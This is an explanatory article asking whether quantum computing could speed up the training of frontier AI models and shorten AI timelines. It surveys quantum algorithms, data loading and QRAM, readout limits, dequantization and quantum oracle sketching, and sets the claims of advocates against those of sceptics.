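# Could quantum computing speed up the training of frontier AI systems and shorten takeoff timelines?

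## Frontier training, quantum computing and the argument that joins them

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Nearly all today are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on text, code and images using very large amounts of computing power. A quantum computer, which is still experimental, stores and processes information in quantum states instead of ordinary bits. For certain mathematical problems, it would need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary, or classical, computer.

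Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of processors running for months. Some physicists and companies argue that quantum computers could speed up training or make much larger training runs possible. If so, AI could reach a given level of ability earlier than forecasts based on conventional chips suggest.

### How developers train a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

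To improve them, developers need one number for how wrong the predictions are. This is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is usually

L(w) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_w(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where w stands for all the weights together and p_w is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of about 1.39 on that token. At 90% the loss drops to about 0.11.

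Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient, ∇L(w), is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises a little. The update is

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. Every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Developers compute the gradient on a batch of text, often some millions of tokens, and repeat the update hundreds of thousands of times. Each update starts from the weights that the last one left, so the updates have to run one after another. What can run in parallel is the arithmetic inside an update.

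Backpropagation computes every entry of the gradient at once. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the model would also give the gradient, but a model with a trillion weights would need a trillion extra runs for a single update. The network is a stack of layers, each of them mostly a matrix multiplication. The software runs the batch forward through the layers and stores each layer's input. It then works back from the loss to the first layer with the chain rule of calculus, combining at each layer the error signal from above with the stored input. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent to train a model, is therefore usually estimated as 6ND, for N weights and D tokens.

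In a 2024 post for the quantum software project PennyLane, David Wakeham applied this rule to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model was rumoured to have 1.76 trillion weights and 13 trillion tokens of training text, which gives about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That count may be several times too high, because according to the same rumours each token passes through only part of the weights. OpenAI used 25,000 Nvidia processors for three months, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost above $100 million. For Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers have since become less willing to publish such figures, and outside estimates for the largest recent runs are roughly between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations.

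In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes many attempts at a task, such as a proof or a computer program, and an automatic checker or a second model scores them. As in pretraining, backpropagation is used to update the model, this time to raise the probability of the token sequences that scored well. But much of the computing goes into writing the attempts, one token at a time, and running the checks.

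### What a quantum computer does

A bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, has a number called an amplitude for each of those values. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains the rules in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*. Reading a qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. A set of n qubits has 2ⁿ possible readings, each with its own amplitude. A quantum computer's basic operations, called gates, change these amplitudes.

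Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (in general, complex), so they can cancel. For example, the Hadamard gate turns a definite 0 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and a definite 1 into 1/√2 and −1/√2. After one gate, a qubit that started at 0 reads 0 or 1 with equal chance. After a second gate, with no reading in between, the two contributions to 0 are ½ and ½, which add up to 1, and the two contributions to 1 are ½ and −½, which cancel. The qubit is then certain to read 0, whereas a coin tossed twice is as random as a coin tossed once. Quantum algorithms depend on this adding and cancelling, which is called interference.

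Aaronson regards the common popular claim that a quantum computer "tries all answers at once" as the basic mistake from which the others follow. It is easy to put qubits into an equal superposition, in which every possible answer has the same amplitude, but reading them then returns one answer at random, which does not require a quantum computer. The algorithm has to arrange the interference so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right one reinforce each other, without knowing in advance which answer is right. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to do this for factoring whole numbers, by using special structure in the problem. For a search problem with no structure to use, Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps, and no quantum method can do essentially better.

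Reading data out of a quantum computer is also limited. Measuring n qubits gives n bits and destroys the superposition, and Holevo's bound limits an n-qubit state to n retrievable classical bits. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) cites this bound as a reason to doubt easy gains in storage. Forty qubits have about 1.1 trillion amplitudes, enough to assign one to each weight of a trillion-weight model, but measuring them returns only forty bits. The state can be prepared and measured repeatedly to recover all the entries, but the number of repetitions is at least proportional to the number of entries, according to *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019). Quantum algorithms therefore work best when the answer is short, such as a factor or the energy of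 a molecule, whereas a training run has to deliver the whole list of weights.

Stray fields and heat also cause errors by disturbing qubits, and can act as accidental measurements. The only known remedy is error correction, which encodes one reliable "logical" qubit in dozens or even thousands of physical ones. A fault-tolerant quantum computer is a machine whose logical qubits stay reliable through long computations. Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum laboratory in 2012, announced a step towards one in Google's *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip*. Willow has 105 physical qubits. The error rate halved each time Neven's team enlarged the grid of encoded qubits, from 3×3 to 5×5 and then to 7×7. In earlier systems, adding qubits had usually increased errors. The team produced a prototype of one logical qubit.

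According to Aaronson, no single number describes how much faster a quantum computer is, because the improvement is in how running time grows with the size of the problem. Researchers call this an asymptotic speedup. The quantum computer is slower and more expensive than a classical one on small problems, and outperforms it only beyond some size, called the crossover point. Where that point falls depends on the resources needed for the whole computation, which includes loading data, correcting errors and reading out results as well as running the algorithm.

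### Where the speedups lie

Sevilla and Moreno, who wrote for AI safety researchers, summarize the gains as usually quadratic and in some cases exponential. Quadratic means that a task of N steps shrinks to about √N. An exponential speedup turns a number of steps that doubles with every small increase in problem size into one that grows only moderately. Problems fall into these classes:

| Problem class | Quantum speedup over the best known classical methods |
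|---|---|
| Factoring whole numbers | Exponential, by Shor's algorithm; threatens widely used encryption |
| Simulating quantum systems | Exponential for many problems in chemistry and physics |
| Systems of linear equations | Exponential, if the data, the matrix and the wanted output meet strict conditions (the HHL algorithm of 2009) |
| Search and optimization | Mostly quadratic, by Grover's algorithm and its relatives; larger for some structured problems |
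| Sampling from random quantum circuits | Very large, and shown on real chips; no known practical use |

Few people dispute the strength of the first two classes. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a future quantum computer. Simulation also needs hardware that doesn't exist yet. Google DeepMind recently used teams of AI agents to reduce the error-corrected qubits needed by a quantum algorithm for modelling nuclear fusion from 5,650 to 4,338, according to CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs*. That is still more than the first error-corrected machines will probably offer.

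Existing quantum chips have gone furthest in sampling. Google's Willow chip finished a benchmark task in under five minutes, and Google estimates that one of the fastest supercomputers would need 10²⁵ years to do the same. The task is to draw outputs from a randomly chosen circuit, which Google notes has no known commercial application. The benchmark does not measure how fast such a chip would multiply matrices.

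The table has no row for training a language model. Proposals to speed up training with a quantum computer recast part of it as a set of linear equations to solve or a list to search, both of which are in the table. The conditions and limits of those methods therefore apply to these proposals too.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that quantum computing would bring fast AI progress forward is really a chain. Written out, it runs:

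1. Compute limits AI progress.
2. Training consists of operations for which quantum speedups exist.
3. Those speedups survive end to end, once one counts data loading, error correction and readout.
4. Machines large enough to deliver them arrive in time.
5. The extra compute becomes extra capability.

The conclusion needs all five. A proponent can be right about four and still have no effect on AI progress to show for it.

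Even some people who doubt the rest of the argument agree that compute limits progress. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) surveyed quantum algorithms for deep learning and were sceptical of their usefulness, but they start from the view that the most effective AI methods use the most computing power and that investment is starting to run into capacity limits. They also mention data as a competing limit, since language models are close to using almost all the text on the web. A developer who lacks data gains less from a faster computer, unless the computer can also generate useful data.

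The premise about operations is hard to judge because a quantum computer could speed up "training" in several ways. It could speed up each matrix multiplication, the calculation of the gradient, or the search for good settings, or it could replace the whole sequence of updates by solving a single large problem. Each approach has its own algorithms and speedup, so a quantum method for inverting matrices, for example, doesn't help developers whose training never inverts one.

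Wakeham's post for PennyLane shows how much the argument depends on the end-to-end premise. He supposes, without deriving it, that someone finds a quadratic speedup for the whole of GPT-4's training, which would reduce 1.4 × 10²⁶ classical operations to about 1.2 × 10¹³ layers of quantum gates. He then estimates from the physics of superconducting qubits that an ideal machine could run a billion layers per second and finish training in about three hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the same post gives the speed of IBM's actual machines at the time as about 1,500 layers per second, and at that rate training would take roughly 250 years. At IBM's cloud price of about a tenth of a cent per layer, it would cost some $12 billion. Neither figure includes error correction. Wakeham says he ignores noise, and he expects that a speedup better than quadratic would probably be needed to offset the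 overhead of correcting errors.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and how fast that happens is a separate question from when it starts. Quantum computing could shorten a timeline only if it sped up training before the forecast date. If AI reached the stated level first on conventional chips, quantum machines could still affect the speed of a takeoff already under way, provided it lasted long enough. Wakeham gives a rough idea of how long useful quantum hardware could take to arrive. Most quantum versions of a language model need about one logical qubit for each dimension in which the model represents a word, or around 10,000. Under an optimistic rule of thumb named after Neven, the number of logical qubits would double every eighteen months from one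 in 2024 and reach 10,000 around 2044.

Sevilla and Moreno advise treating a quantum computer as a black-box accelerator for AI. They expect it to make known methods faster but think it is unlikely to supply new ideas about how intelligence works. Its arrival would then resemble a compute overhang, meaning newly available computing power that existing AI methods can use at once. This comparison overstates the benefit to training, because a quantum processor speeds up only the routines for which someone has found a good quantum algorithm, while new conventional chips speed up almost everything a developer does.

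### Who makes the argument, and in what form

Neven is the argument's most prominent advocate, and he has made stronger and weaker versions of it. According to the University of Arizona biography *TSC Speaker 2026*, his laboratory aims to build processors and algorithms "to dramatically accelerate computational tasks for machine intelligence". Explaining in the Willow announcement of December 2024 why he had left AI for quantum computing, he wrote that quantum algorithms have "fundamental scaling laws on their side" and that similar scaling advantages exist for many of the basic computational tasks of AI. He expects quantum computation to be indispensable for collecting training data that classical machines cannot get, for "training and optimizing certain learning architectures", and for modelling systems in which quantum effects matter.

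Only the middle one is a claim about training. Neven did not say how large the speedup would be or when it would come. He also did not say which "certain" architectures he meant, so they may or may not include the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

The longer essay he wrote with the Caltech physicist Maria Spiropulu adds some detail, mostly on data and optimization. They describe a quantum computer as a programmable laboratory that would produce accurate data about molecules, proteins or fusion plasmas for conventional AI models to train on. They say that for many classes of optimization problem, a quantum computer reaches an equally good approximate solution in quadratically fewer steps, and sometimes in exponentially fewer. They count at least seventy known algorithms with a scaling advantage and regard many of them as useful for AI. They are more careful about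 the compute bottleneck, and write in their abstract that Quantum AI "might" help with machine learning's growing demand for data and computing power.

Better data about molecules would improve chemistry models. This route to AI progress is separate from training general-purpose systems faster, and it can succeed even if every proposal for quantum training fails. Public statements tend to conflate the two. In its listing for *Building the quantum-AI future with Hartmut Neven and Jeff Dean*, a session at its May 2026 developer conference, Google promised that quantum "unlocks new ways for AI models to train" in the same sentence as learning from complex data and speeding up scientific discovery.

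A second version of the argument starts from energy and cost. *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the organisation's views, presents quantum computing as a possible way past the limits of classical machines in speed, energy use and scale. It suggests that quantum machine learning may eventually cut the computing and energy needs of some AI workloads, but adds that nobody has demonstrated this at scale and that experts expect no widespread commercial use within the next decade. The nearer-term benefits it describes come from "quantum-inspired" methods, which use mathematics from physics to compress language models and run entirely on ordinary hardware. Some research reports that these methods reduce memory and computation by a factor of 10 to 100. Such savings effectively give AI developers more compute,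 but they do not come from quantum computers. A European status paper, *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025), also takes a middle position. It reports early evidence of advantage on specific machine learning problems, but says a clearer advantage will probably require large fault-tolerant machines, which it calls a longer-term objective.

The boldest recent forecast comes from Haimeng Zhao, a physicist at Caltech and Google Quantum AI. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, published on Quantum Frontiers, he writes of "quantum-enhanced AI overpowering classical AI". He can point to a theorem, proved with Neven and other co-authors, that a small quantum computer can classify large amounts of ordinary data, or reduce them to a few explanatory variables, with exponentially less memory than any classical machine of the same accuracy. The method, quantum oracle sketching,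 feeds data samples to the quantum machine one at a time and then discards them. In simulations on film reviews and on gene-activity data from single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits performed the same tasks as a classical memory ten thousand to a million times larger.

This is probably the strongest result that proponents have for ordinary, non-quantum data. The proven advantage is in the size of the machine. The quantum computer still has to take in samples one by one, and the number it needs grows roughly in line with the size of the dataset. The tasks are linear classification and dimension reduction, which were standard machine learning before deep networks became dominant. Zhao writes that the results do not yet imply any immediate use for generative AI such as large language models. He bases his forecast on a comparison between quantum AI today and machine learning before the deep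 learning era, when researchers relied on rigorous analysis because they lacked the computing power for large-scale trial and error.

Shai Phillips goes further than the physicists do in *The Unexaggerated Magic of Quantum*, a 2024 column for the trade publication The Quantum Insider. He argues that exponential speedups for training neural networks already exist in theory. His main example is an algorithm by Junyu Liu, Jens Eisert and colleagues, built on HHL, that performs gradient descent with such a speedup for models that are "sufficiently dissipative and sparse", which roughly means that most of their weights are zero and errors die away as training goes on.

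Several of these advocates have a stake in quantum technology. Google builds quantum computers, Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, and Phillips works in the industry. That is a reason to look closely at the conditions attached to their claims, but it does not make the theorems less true.

### The sceptics' position

The sceptics accept that quantum computers work and that some of their speedups are enormous. Aaronson helped to develop the benchmarks on which Google's chips beat supercomputers, and he expects quantum machines to solve in minutes a few specific problems that would take classical ones longer than the age of the universe. But he doubts the broader claims that quantum computing will revolutionize machine learning, optimization and finance, about which he told IEEE Spectrum that "skepticism was always warranted".

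Gundlach and colleagues give the most complete version of the case. They looked for places in the deep learning pipeline, from data cleaning to network training, where a quantum algorithm might help, and found three obstacles.

The most basic is speed. They estimate that a quantum computer built from superconducting qubits is at a disadvantage of about 10¹³ against graphics processors at the same cost. A factor of a thousand comes from slower elementary operations, another hundred from error correction, and the remaining hundred million from parallelism, because a dollar buys far more simultaneous operations on conventional chips. If a classical method takes N steps and a quantum one takes √N, the two take equally long when 10¹³ × √N = N. That gives N = 10²⁶, which is close to Wakeham's count for the whole of GPT-4's training. On these figures, even his imagined speedup, applied to the entire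 run as one problem, would make the quantum machine little faster than the classical one. Existing quantum algorithms for matrix multiplication or attention (the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others) work on far smaller pieces of the run, so they gain less from better scaling.

The next obstacle is memory, because many of the more promising algorithms depend on quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device that would let the computer query stored classical data in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a fault-tolerant QRAM may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or infeasible.

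The last obstacle is that the algorithms with exponential speedups, which could in principle overcome a handicap of 10¹³, achieve those speedups only in special cases. The matrix may have to be sparse, the dataset may have to be easy to cluster, or the user may have to accept a summary of the answer instead of the full list of numbers. Gundlach and colleagues examined the Liu algorithm that Phillips relies on and found its conditions too complicated to match with the networks people train. They conclude that without such a "leap", quantum computers will not meaningfully affect deep learning in the next decade or two.

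Past disappointments add to the doubts. Zhao and colleagues, who argue the other side, summarize them fairly: proposed speedups often apply only to contrived problems, adjustable quantum circuits, which are tuned like neural networks, can be hard to train, and many supposed advantages disappeared when someone found a classical algorithm that did nearly as well (called dequantization). They also write that compelling end-to-end advantages exist for only a few specialized tasks, mainly codebreaking and quantum simulation. The two sides disagree more about how well this record predicts future progress than about the record itself.

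Phillips objects that the sceptical papers prove less than people take from them. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, by Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer, and *Focus beyond quadratic speedups*, by Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google, both conclude that quadratic speedups are too small for practical advantage on foreseeable machines. Phillips points out that this conclusion doesn't cover exponential speedups and assumes today's algorithms and error correction. His reasoning is valid, but the case for a speedup then depends entirely on the exponential algorithms, and he concedes that loading the data, extracting the answer and an extra factor in the running time are all serious hurdles for them. The disagreement is therefore about whether training a real frontier model, with its dense matrices and trillion-number output, can meet the conditions for an exponential speedup.

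Gundlach and colleagues list several ways they could be wrong. They extrapolate from superconducting hardware, and photonic machines might be much faster. Progress in graphics processors may stall in the 2030s, which would make it easier for quantum hardware to catch up. Their model also covers only algorithms whose running time theorists can work out, and deep learning grew largely out of methods that worked in practice before anyone could explain them. Quantum researchers have had little chance to work that way, because classical computers can simulate only small quantum circuits. Working fault-tolerant machines might let them discover useful training methods that nobody can predict today. Zhao hopes for this too, and nobody can rule it out in advance. But the benefit would come only after years of trial and error, which could not begin until the machines were running.

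## Loading data into a quantum computer and reading results out

Any quantum training method has to convert ordinary numbers into a quantum state and, at the end, convert a quantum state back into ordinary numbers. Published speedups often leave out these conversions. Stefano Markidis points out in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) that many analyses assume the data is already loaded and don't count the resources needed to load it. For a large dataset, loading can take more resources than the rest of the computation.

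### Packing a list into amplitudes

The most compact way to put a list of numbers into a quantum state is to use the numbers as amplitudes, which researchers call amplitude encoding. Because squared amplitudes have to add up to 1, one first divides the list by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. The list (1, −2, 2, 4) has length 5, so its amplitudes are 0.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and two qubits hold them:

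|x⟩ = 0.2|00⟩ − 0.4|01⟩ + 0.4|10⟩ + 0.8|11⟩

Here |01⟩ stands for the reading 01. Measuring this state gives 11 with 64% probability and 00 with 4% probability. In general, N numbers fit into log₂ N qubits, rounded up, so 40 qubits are enough for a trillion weights. Angle encoding, which uses each number to set the angle of a gate, is simpler but usually takes far more qubits.

A standard way to prepare such a state is to halve the list repeatedly. The first rotation divides the probability between the two halves of the list, here 20% for (1, −2) and 80% for (2, 4). Two more rotations, which depend on the value of the first qubit, divide the probability within each half and set the signs. This takes three rotations for four numbers and N − 1 for N numbers.

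The 40-qubit state therefore takes about 1.1 trillion rotations. At one rotation per microsecond, which would be fast for an error-corrected machine, loading the weights once would take almost 13 days. A conventional cluster reads the same weights from its memory in a fraction of a second. An algorithm that has to repeat its measurement must reload the weights each time.

A better loading method would not help much. Zhao and colleagues show that N unrelated numbers need on the order of N gates, because each gate has only a fixed number of adjustable settings. Extra qubits let many of the gates run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Tables that follow a short rule, such as one with a single non-zero entry, can be loaded with fewer gates. However, Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, a survey of quantum memory, show by a counting argument that only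 an exponentially small fraction of tables have such a shortcut. Nobody knows a short rule for the weights of a trained language model, and a developer who knew one would have little need to train the model.

### Quantum random access memory

QRAM is the proposed way around slow loading. Given a superposition of addresses i, it would return the matching superposition of entries xᵢ, which *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021) writes as

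Σ aᵢ |i⟩|0⟩ → Σ aᵢ |i⟩|xᵢ⟩

The algorithm can then turn each entry into an amplitude by rotating one more qubit through an angle that depends on the entry. A lookup would take time proportional to the logarithm of the number of entries, so a trillion entries would need some multiple of 40 steps instead of a trillion. Many of the exponential speedups proposed for machine learning depend on lookups this fast.

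The best-known design, the bucket brigade, is a binary tree of N − 1 switches with the data at the bottom. The address enters one bit at a time. The first bit sets the top switch to left or right, the next bit travels in that direction and sets a switch one level down, and so on until a path is open to one entry. An address in superposition opens a superposition of paths. After the entry travels back up the tree, the machine runs the steps in reverse, because any trace of the address left in the tree would act as a measurement.

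In the circuit version that Jaques and Rattew describe, each switch consists of two qubits. Supplying a 40-qubit state from a memory of 2⁴⁰ one-bit entries would then require about 2.2 trillion qubits for the switches alone.

Control is the more disputed problem. In an ordinary memory chip, a switch can stay off until a signal reaches it, so one access uses energy in only about log N switches. In a QRAM, measuring which switches are on the path would collapse the superposition, so the controller has to act on every switch in the same way. Each lookup then takes energy or control effort in proportion to N, even if it takes little time. Jaques and Rattew call this active QRAM.

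Error correction strengthens their objection, because every logical qubit needs ordinary processors to detect and correct its errors. A QRAM that holds a dense N × N matrix (one with few zeros) needs about N² such processors. Those processors could multiply the matrix by a vector in time proportional to log N, about as long as one QRAM lookup takes. Jaques and Rattew prove that, for a broad class of linear algebra problems, this removes any asymptotic quantum advantage on dense matrices, which include the weight matrices of language models. For sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, an advantage remains only at an intermediate scale, where wiring is expensive but signal delay is still negligible.

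A passive QRAM would avoid the control overhead. Once started, it would run without outside intervention, much as light passes through a fixed arrangement of mirrors. But running without intervention also rules out active error correction, so the parts have to be nearly perfect. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* cites a 2015 analysis that found the required quality physically unrealistic, and a 2021 analysis by Connor Hann and colleagues that found QRAM more robust than people had thought. In Hann's analysis, the error of a bucket-brigade lookup grows only with the square of log N, where N is the number of entries. Jaques and Rattew accept this result and calculate how reliable each part must be. For 2⁵⁰ entries and a total error of one in a thousand, each part may fail about four times in ten million uses. For a trillion entries, it may fail about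 six times in ten million, which is still a far lower error rate than that of the gates in today's machines.

Some of this depends on how much noise the application can tolerate. Jaques and Rattew note that language models still work reasonably well when developers round their weights to eight bits or even two, so a model might also tolerate a noisy QRAM. They do not rule out a practical advantage if someone builds a good passive device. They also consider small quantum lookups useful. Designs for factoring and chemistry use tables of 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵ bits, and the published estimates already include resources proportional to the size of the table. Training sets would need far larger tables, and Zhao and colleagues, who want quantum machine learning to succeed, also consider it unclear how anyone would build an efficient, fault-tolerant QRAM.

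### Getting the weights out

Holevo's bound allows at most 40 bits to be read from each preparation of a 40-qubit state. Reading out about 1.1 trillion eight-bit weights, or 8.8 trillion bits, therefore takes at least 220 billion preparations, and in practice many more.

Suppose a quantum algorithm has produced d weights as amplitudes x₁ to x_d, scaled to a total length of 1, and the developer measures M copies of the state. Entry i comes up with probability pᵢ = xᵢ², and its observed frequency is typically off by about √(pᵢ/M). Taking the square root to recover the size of xᵢ turns this into an error of about 1/(2√M), which is the same for every entry. The squared errors of all d entries add up to d/(4M). For the whole list to be within a distance ε of the true one, the developer needs about

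M ≈ d / (4ε²)

copies, and further measurements to find the signs. Measuring many copies jointly does not improve the scaling. If the machine can also run the preparing circuit backwards, more elaborate methods reduce 1/ε² to about 1/ε, but the factor d remains.

For 2⁴⁰ weights and an error of 1%, the formula gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ copies. At a microsecond per copy, producing them would take one machine 87 years. Allowing an error of 10% would reduce the time to about ten months. A microsecond is very optimistic, because every copy requires repeating the whole quantum computation that produced the weights, including loading its data. Many machines could share the work, but each would have to be a full-size quantum computer.

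Keeping most weights at zero, as in the training proposal built on the HHL algorithm, reduces the work of readout because there are fewer weights to read. Gradient descent adds to that work if a classical computer applies each update, because the quantum machine then has to send out a new gradient and load new weights hundreds of thousands of times.

### How classical sampling caught up

Many exponential speedups turned out to come from the way the data were stored, even when QRAM was assumed to add no overhead. Product recommendation was the case that established this. The input is a table of m users and n products, and the usual assumption is that a small number k of taste patterns explains most of it, which makes the table close to a low-rank matrix. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented a quantum algorithm for this problem in March 2016. According to *A brief history of quantum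 vs classical computational advantage* (2024), its running time grew with log(mn) and a power of k, while that of the best classical methods at the time grew with a power of m and n. It was one of the few exponential speedups for a practical machine learning task.

The algorithm prepares a user's row of predicted ratings as a quantum state and measures it, which returns one product, most likely a highly rated one, rather than the whole row. To prepare states quickly, it needs the table stored as a binary tree for each row. For the row (1, −2, 2, 4), the bottom level of the tree holds the squares 1, 4, 4 and 16 along with the signs of the original entries, the level above holds the sums 5 and 20, and the top holds 25. The halving recipe for amplitude encoding uses the ratios between these numbers.

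Ewin Tang, then a student advised by Scott Aaronson, showed in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018) that a classical computer can use the same tree to do nearly everything a quantum computer can. A classical program can start at the top, go right with probability 20/25 and then right again with probability 16/20, so it picks the last entry with probability 16/25, or 64%. Measuring the quantum state gives the same probability. Each classical draw takes about log n steps.

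Tang's algorithm uses such draws to pick a modest number of rows and columns, favouring those with large entries. In a table of low rank the rows are blends of a few patterns, so the small sample contains nearly all the patterns, and an ordinary computer can extract them from it. The program then estimates how strongly a user matches each pattern, again by sampling. To estimate the inner product x·y, it draws an index i with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and records yᵢ‖x‖²/xᵢ. The average of these records is x·y, because

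Σ (xᵢ²/‖x‖²) · (yᵢ‖x‖²/xᵢ) = Σ xᵢyᵢ

The whole procedure's running time, like the quantum algorithm's, grows with log(mn) and a power of k. Both algorithms need the trees, and building them takes at least one step per entry.

Tang and others later dequantized principal component analysis (which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset), low-rank linear systems and a general framework that covers most quantum linear algebra. A polynomial gap remains between the quantum and dequantized algorithms, and its size is now known for one important setting. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of algorithm by the number of times they query the data. The comparison depends on a property of the matrix A, ρ = ‖A‖_F/‖A‖, where ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries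 and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. Roughly, ρ² counts the directions in which A has a substantial effect. For well-behaved linear systems at a fixed accuracy, quantum algorithms need about ρ queries and the best sampling algorithms need about ρ⁴. The team, at JPMorganChase, proved that no sampling algorithm can do much better in the worst case. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, found the central proof, which the team then rewrote and checked.

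A fourth-power gap is more promising for quantum computing than the quadratic one that sceptics usually attack, but in a neural network it applies to small matrices. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, ρ is at most 100, so the quantum algorithm needs about 100 queries, while a classical one can read all 100 million entries. A graphics processor does that in about a tenth of a millisecond, and 100 queries at a microsecond each would take as long, even with a perfect QRAM. With the cost handicap of 10¹³ that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the two methods would break even at a ρ of about 20,000. A well-behaved matrix with that value has over 400 million rows. Chakrabarti and colleagues also leave out the work of building the data structures for both the quantum and classical algorithms.

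The sampling methods used for dequantization depend on low rank, and they can fail on matrices that are sparse but have high rank. Jaques and Rattew add that sampling does work for some sparse problems, provided the calculation applies the matrix only a fixed number of times. Solving a large linear system accurately can require many applications, and in those cases HHL and its successors keep an exponential advantage over known classical methods. Dense matrices of high rank don't get this advantage, because ρ, and therefore the amount of quantum computation, grows with the square root of the matrix's width. An exponential speedup for training therefore needs a source of sparsity, which ordinary dense networks do not provide.

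### Quantum oracle sketching

Quantum oracle sketching, which Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026, does without QRAM by building each query from its stream of data samples.

In the simplest version the data are a table f with N entries, each 0 or 1, and the samples are random pairs of an address x and its entry f(x). The query that the algorithm needs flips the sign of the amplitude of every address where f(x) = 1. For each sample that arrives, the machine rotates the amplitude of that one address by a small angle,

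θ = πN f(x) / M

where M is the number of samples for the query. Each address comes up about M/N times, so its rotations add up to π, which amounts to a change of sign. With 1,000 addresses and a million samples, each address comes up about 1,000 times, give or take 32, and its total angle is off by about 3%.

It was not obvious that this would work, since random input tends to destroy a superposition. For random rotations in general, the known error grows like N²/M, and a single query would use up N² samples, which leaves no advantage. Zhao and colleagues found that the error falls to about N/M when every rotation acts on its own address, because errors at different addresses do not mix. Each query needs fresh samples, and an algorithm with Q queries has to make each of them Q times more accurate to keep its total error at ε. The total number of samples is therefore proportional to

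M ∝ N Q² / ε

Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the square, which reflects the rule that probabilities are squared amplitudes. They then extend the method to vectors, sparse matrices and noisy or correlated data.

The theorem about memory covers linear systems as well as two-way classification and dimension reduction. A quantum computer whose size grows only with a power of log D can handle data with D features, whereas any classical machine with fewer than about D^0.99 units of memory fails. The proof of the classical limit uses data in which each useful fact is spread over a long block of noisy samples. A machine has to carry partial information from one block to the next, and with S bits of memory it can carry only S bits. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical machine without enough memory also needs vastly more samples. The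 proof does not depend on unproven conjectures about what classical computers can do.

Readout uses repeated measurements to build a small classical model, which can then label any new item that has few non-zero features. This stays within Holevo's bound because the user gets the predictions but not the full list of D weights.

The numerical tests involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, distinguishing cell types among some 68,000 human blood cells, and finding the main direction of variation in each dataset. Classical streaming programs with too little memory had to merge unrelated words or genes at random, which lowered their accuracy. The reported saving is a factor of ten thousand compared with these programs and a factor of a million compared with methods that store the whole dataset. The quantum machine uses fewer than 60 logical qubits because the number needed grows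 only with the logarithm of the table's dimensions.

The absolute savings are small. A unit of classical memory here is one stored number, so ten thousand times 60 is 600,000 numbers, or about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. A million times 60 is 240 megabytes, which fits in any phone's memory. The ratio would matter for far larger datasets. Zhao wrote on Quantum Frontiers that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would take datasets and processing times on the same scale.

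Zhao and colleagues solved the classification and dimension-reduction problems on ordinary computers, without running or simulating the quantum circuits. They relied on their theorem that the quantum method converges to the same solution, given enough samples. It is not yet known how many samples real data would require, and they write that a naive estimate from their bounds gives impractical numbers. If the signal that decides a label is around 10⁻⁴, one simple readout method could require on the order of 10⁸ passes over the data, while the classical streaming programs converged within tens of passes. They think the true figure may be much lower, because a correct label does not require an accurate simulation of the whole circuit. For now, they claim only that the method saves memory.

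Markidis, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tested how practical the method is in September 2026. His main objection is that the quantum state has to survive while samples arrive one after another from outside, and each sample has to change a computation already in progress. Today's quantum computers mostly run finished programs in batches and cannot do this. So he built an offline version, in which an ordinary computer gathers the samples first and compiles them into a circuit. This gives up the proven memory advantage, because something has to store the circuit.

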